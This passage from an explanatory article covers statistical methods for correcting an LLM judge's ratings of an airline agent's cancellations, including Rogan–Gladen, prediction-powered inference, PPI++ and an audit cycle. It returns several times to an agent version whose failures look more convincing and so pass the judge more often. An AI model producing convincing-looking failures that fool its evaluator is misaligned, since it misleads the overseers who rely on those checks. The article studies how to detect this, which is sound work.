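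The correction fails if the error rates have changed. In the previous section, a new version of the agent succeeded only 40% of the time, but its failures looked more convincing, so the pass rate rose to 80%. With the old error rates, the correction gives (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.73, and the airline would conclude that the agent had improved from 60% to 73%. With the new false-pass rate of 0.70, the correction gives the right answer, (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.25 = 0.40, but the airline can only learn that rate by verifying some of the new version's failures.

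### Verifying a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects the judge's pass rate without using the two error rates. The judge rates every cancellation, and the airline verifies a random sample. For each cancellation in the sample, the airline subtracts the judge's rating from the verified outcome. It then adds the average difference to the judge's pass rate for the rest.

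Suppose the airline verifies 100 cancellations. The judge passed 73 of them, and 60 of the 100 succeeded, so the average difference between outcome and verdict is −0.13. Adding that difference to the judge's pass rate on the other cancellations gives the estimated success rate. If the judge passed 73% of the others, the estimate is 60%. If it passed 75%, the estimate is 62%, because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer passes than the rest.

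With a poor judge, this can be less accurate than ignoring the ratings and using the 100 outcomes alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the ratings a weight, λ:

estimate = success rate in sample + λ(pass rate elsewhere − pass rate in sample).

The original method uses λ = 1, while setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best value of λ depends on how closely the ratings follow the outcomes. It is about 0.67 for the original agent and 0.37 for the new version, whose failures are more convincing. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, if the judge rates 10,000 cancellations and the airline verifies another 100 chosen at random.

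| Method | Original agent (60% success) | New version (40% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified outcomes alone | ±9.6 | ±9.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the sample | ±12.7 | ±30.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±8.2 | ±10.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±7.7 | ±9.1 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than using the verified outcomes alone, but it lets the airline reuse old labels if the judge's error rates stay the same.

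### What each method assumes

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the judge passes the same share of successes, and the same share of failures, as when the airline measured the judge's error rates, but the agent's success rate can change. Suppose the success rate falls from 60% to 40% while the judge's error rates stay the same. The pass rate falls to 62%, and the correction gives the true success rate, (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.40. Subtracting the old 13-point difference between the pass rate and the success rate would give 49%.

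Prediction-powered inference assumes instead that the verified sample represents the cancellations the airline wants to know about. With a new random sample, it works even when failures have become more convincing. If the airline verifies 100 of the new version's cancellations, it should find that the judge passed about 80 and that about 40 succeeded, so it would subtract 40 percentage points from the 80% pass rate. Both methods assume that the verified outcomes are right.

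*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when researchers use the same pair of error rates for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
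|---|---|---|
| *True lead* | *+0.3* | *+4.8* |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, even further from the truth than the raw pass rates. The gap between the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but overestimated its lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

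An operator could have spotted the problem in biology by comparing those two gaps, which Fiedler recommends reporting. The same check would not have been enough in mathematics, where the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant, yet sharing the error rates still produced a false lead for Qwen.

### How many verified outcomes can a judge replace?

With unlimited ratings, the value of a judge depends on the correlation ρ between its ratings and the outcomes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that the best method of this kind makes each verified outcome as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) verified outcomes without the judge. For the airline's original agent and judge, ρ is about 0.61, so 100 verified cancellations are as informative as about 158 without the judge. For the new version, 100 are only as informative as about 110.

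Dorner and colleagues also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the agent, even millions of the judge's ratings can't cut the number of verified outcomes needed by more than half.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its episodes and a judge rates about 90% of them correctly. If the judge passes no failures and wrongly rejects one success in nine, its ratings make each verified outcome as informative as 1.8 verified outcomes alone. If the judge passes everything, it is still right 90% of the time, but its ratings add no information. The better the agent, the more the estimate of its success rate depends on a few failures, and a judge that makes as many mistakes as the agent easily obscures them.

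In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Whether this limit applies depends on how accurate the judge's verdicts are, not on which model is more capable overall. A judge that can open the payment record may know more than the agent did when it issued the refund, and could then reduce the number of labels further.

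High accuracy doesn't limit a judge's bias by much either. A judge that is right 85% of the time can put an agent's success rate up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, its ratings can reliably rank two agents only if their success rates differ by more than 30 points. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this by creating a series of steadily better imaginary models, made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers on MMLU. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on MMLU, got their order badly wrong when it judged them.

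The Rogan–Gladen correction needs an even better judge to be worthwhile. Under a formula by Lee and colleagues, a judge that is equally accurate on successes and failures must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to beat using the same labels alone. That threshold is for the most favourable case, an agent that succeeds half the time. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the threshold rises to about 93%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

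### Getting more from a few labels

Estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible when there are only 20 or 30 verified outcomes. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) limit this problem with constrained maximum likelihood. Their method finds the success rate, true-pass rate and false-pass rate that together make all the observed labels and ratings most probable, while restricting the error rates to ranges that the verified outcomes make plausible.

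Each range comes from the same beta rule that an operator can use for trust. For example, if the judge has passed 8 of 20 verified failures, the rule turns a flat starting curve into Beta(9,13). The middle 75% of this curve runs from about 29% to 53%, so the method searches for the false-pass rate only in that range. More verified failures would narrow the range.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on an LLM classifier of toxic comments and on a set of potentially unsafe responses. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating error rates separately for groups of cases with similar judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. A 30% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when few labels were available.

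If the true error rates fall outside the ranges, the estimate will have a small bias. With fixed limits, collecting more data doesn't remove this bias, so an unconstrained method eventually does better. The paper's proofs cover only fixed limits, not the ranges estimated from data in its experiments. They also show that for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a small mistake in the assumed true-pass rate does nine times as much harm as an equal mistake in the false-pass rate. An operator of a reliable agent therefore shouldn't check only failures.

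*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human ratings needed to estimate how strongly a judge's scores correlate with people's. Several other models first score every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its correlation with them over the whole set. People rate only that subset.

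Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, or matched the random subset's accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. In a medical example, it saved $1,041.67 in experts' time. The method relies on the other models' scores to show which subset is typical. Those scores may not be a useful guide if the models share errors that people don't make.

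Metric Match can help an airline decide whether a judge is worth using, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent succeeds. The airline still needs a random sample for that, because the selected subset may contain too many or too few successes.

### What to do about a single rating

Suppose the original judge rates 1,000 cancellations and passes 730, of which 570 succeeded. A correction lowers the estimated success rate to 60%, but the 160 failures are still marked as passes, so each pass has a 78% chance of being right. That chance also depends on the agent, and for the new version it would be only 48%.

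Adjusting a judge's ratings for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, can make them less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested an adjustment for length on news summaries, and the judge's success at finding the best summaries fell from 0.52 to 0.43. People also tended to prefer the longer summaries in that set, so the adjustment removed useful information about quality.

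The airline can instead have the judge assess each proposed cancellation before it goes through, and send doubtful cases to a person. At the earlier costs, letting the agent act alone gains $10 if the cancellation is right and loses $40 if it is wrong. Letting all 730 passes through would lose $700 compared with having staff handle them. But suppose the judge is confident about 500 of the passes, of which 450 are right, and unsure about the other 230, of which 120 are right. If only the confident passes go through and staff handle the rest, the airline gains $2,500.

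Because judges can be overconfident, the airline has to measure these success rates by verifying outcomes at each confidence level. The judge also has less information before an action than after it, so error rates measured on finished episodes may not apply to judgments made before the action.

Escalation also depends on staff checking each case instead of approving it out of habit. If the judge wrongly passes a case with high confidence, staff never see it.

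The airline should therefore also verify a random share of the confident passes, which lets it estimate the overall success rate. Suppose staff find that the agent was right in 150 of the 500 cases sent to them, and in 45 of a random 50 of the 500 confident passes. The estimate is then 150 + 10 × 45 = 600 successes in 1,000. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, because staff have already checked the most uncertain half.

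### A practical audit cycle

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. It recommends scoring the same output several times to check whether the judge is consistent, and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. It also recommends using several judges, either giving each one a single criterion or having at least two different models score the same output.

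Comparing judges with experts is the most important of these checks, because judges can be consistent and agree with each other but still be wrong. Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams notice problems without immediate human review, but measuring the judges' errors may work better than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that modelling each judge's error rates with five human-labelled datasets reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half the largest error of the best combination of 14 models.

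A chance-corrected score such as kappa can warn an airline about a poor judge, but it doesn't say how far to adjust the success rate. For that, the airline could repeat the following cycle, perhaps monthly:

1. Pick a random sample of each kind of task, including actions that someone blocked, and wait long enough for late failures to appear.
2. Verify the outcomes without showing the checkers the judge's verdicts.
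3. Calculate the judge's true-pass and false-pass rates for each kind of task, with confidence intervals.
4. Correct the success rates and update the trust estimates.
5. Start again with new samples after any change to the agent, and retest the judge after any change to its model, prompt or rubric.

Hiding the verdicts matters because people who see them tend to shift their own judgments towards them. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a controlled study in which crowdworkers saw an AI's suggested labels. They worked no faster, but they became more confident and chose labels closer to the suggestions. The model then scored better when researchers tested it against the crowdworkers' labels.

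The airline also has to decide how many people should check each case. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on simulations of how to divide a fixed number of ratings. Using a few raters on each of many examples worked best for measuring agreement with the majority, while capturing the range of opinion took more than ten raters per example. If a payment record shows whether a refund arrived, one checker per cancellation is probably enough, and the airline can spend the rest of its budget on checking more cancellations.

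Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of task prevents large errors in estimating the agent's success rate. Suppose the judge passes 25% of failed single bookings and 70% of failed group bookings, and two-thirds of all failures are single bookings. Its overall false-pass rate is 40%. If the agent gets 33% of group bookings right and the judge passes 95% of the correct ones, the pass rate for group bookings is 78%. Correcting this with the overall false-pass rate would give a success rate of about 70%, more than twice the true 33%.

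When updating a trust estimate, the airline shouldn't count every rating as a verified outcome. With 100 verified outcomes and 10,000 ratings, the best estimate for the original agent is about as precise as one from 157 verified outcomes alone. The airline could therefore add about 94 successes and 63 failures to its beta distribution. Adding all the ratings, 7,300 passes and 2,700 fails, would make the airline almost certain of the wrong rate.

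Changing the judge takes less verification work than changing the agent. The airline can measure a new judge's error rates on cancellations it has already verified. If it changes the agent, it has to verify new cancellations because the new version produces different failures.

Even a change to the rubric can alter the error rates. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges were more lenient about a rule when it was part of a longer list. In one example, a chatbot said melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked the full set. An airline that adds ten criteria to its rubric might therefore see its pass rate rise on the old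 ones.

Results can also shift when the operator has changed nothing. Scale AI's *smoothing out llm variance* reports that results from the same judge-based test varied by as much as 10–15% from day to day. To catch this, an airline can keep a fixed set of cancellations with verified outcomes and have the judge rate them again before each audit. If the judge passes more of the known failures than before, the airline should remeasure its error rates before using that month's ratings.
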